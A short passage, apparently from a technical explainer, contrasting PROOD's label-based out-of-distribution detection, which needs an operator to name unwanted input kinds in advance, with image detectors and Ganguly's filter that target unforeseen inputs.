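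PROOD also uses "out-of-distribution" differently from the image detectors. It treats an input as OOD if the input matches a label, and it is trained on synthetic examples of such inputs. With PROOD, an operator must name each kind of unwanted input in advance, whereas Ganguly's filter and most image detectors are meant to catch inputs that nobody foresaw.
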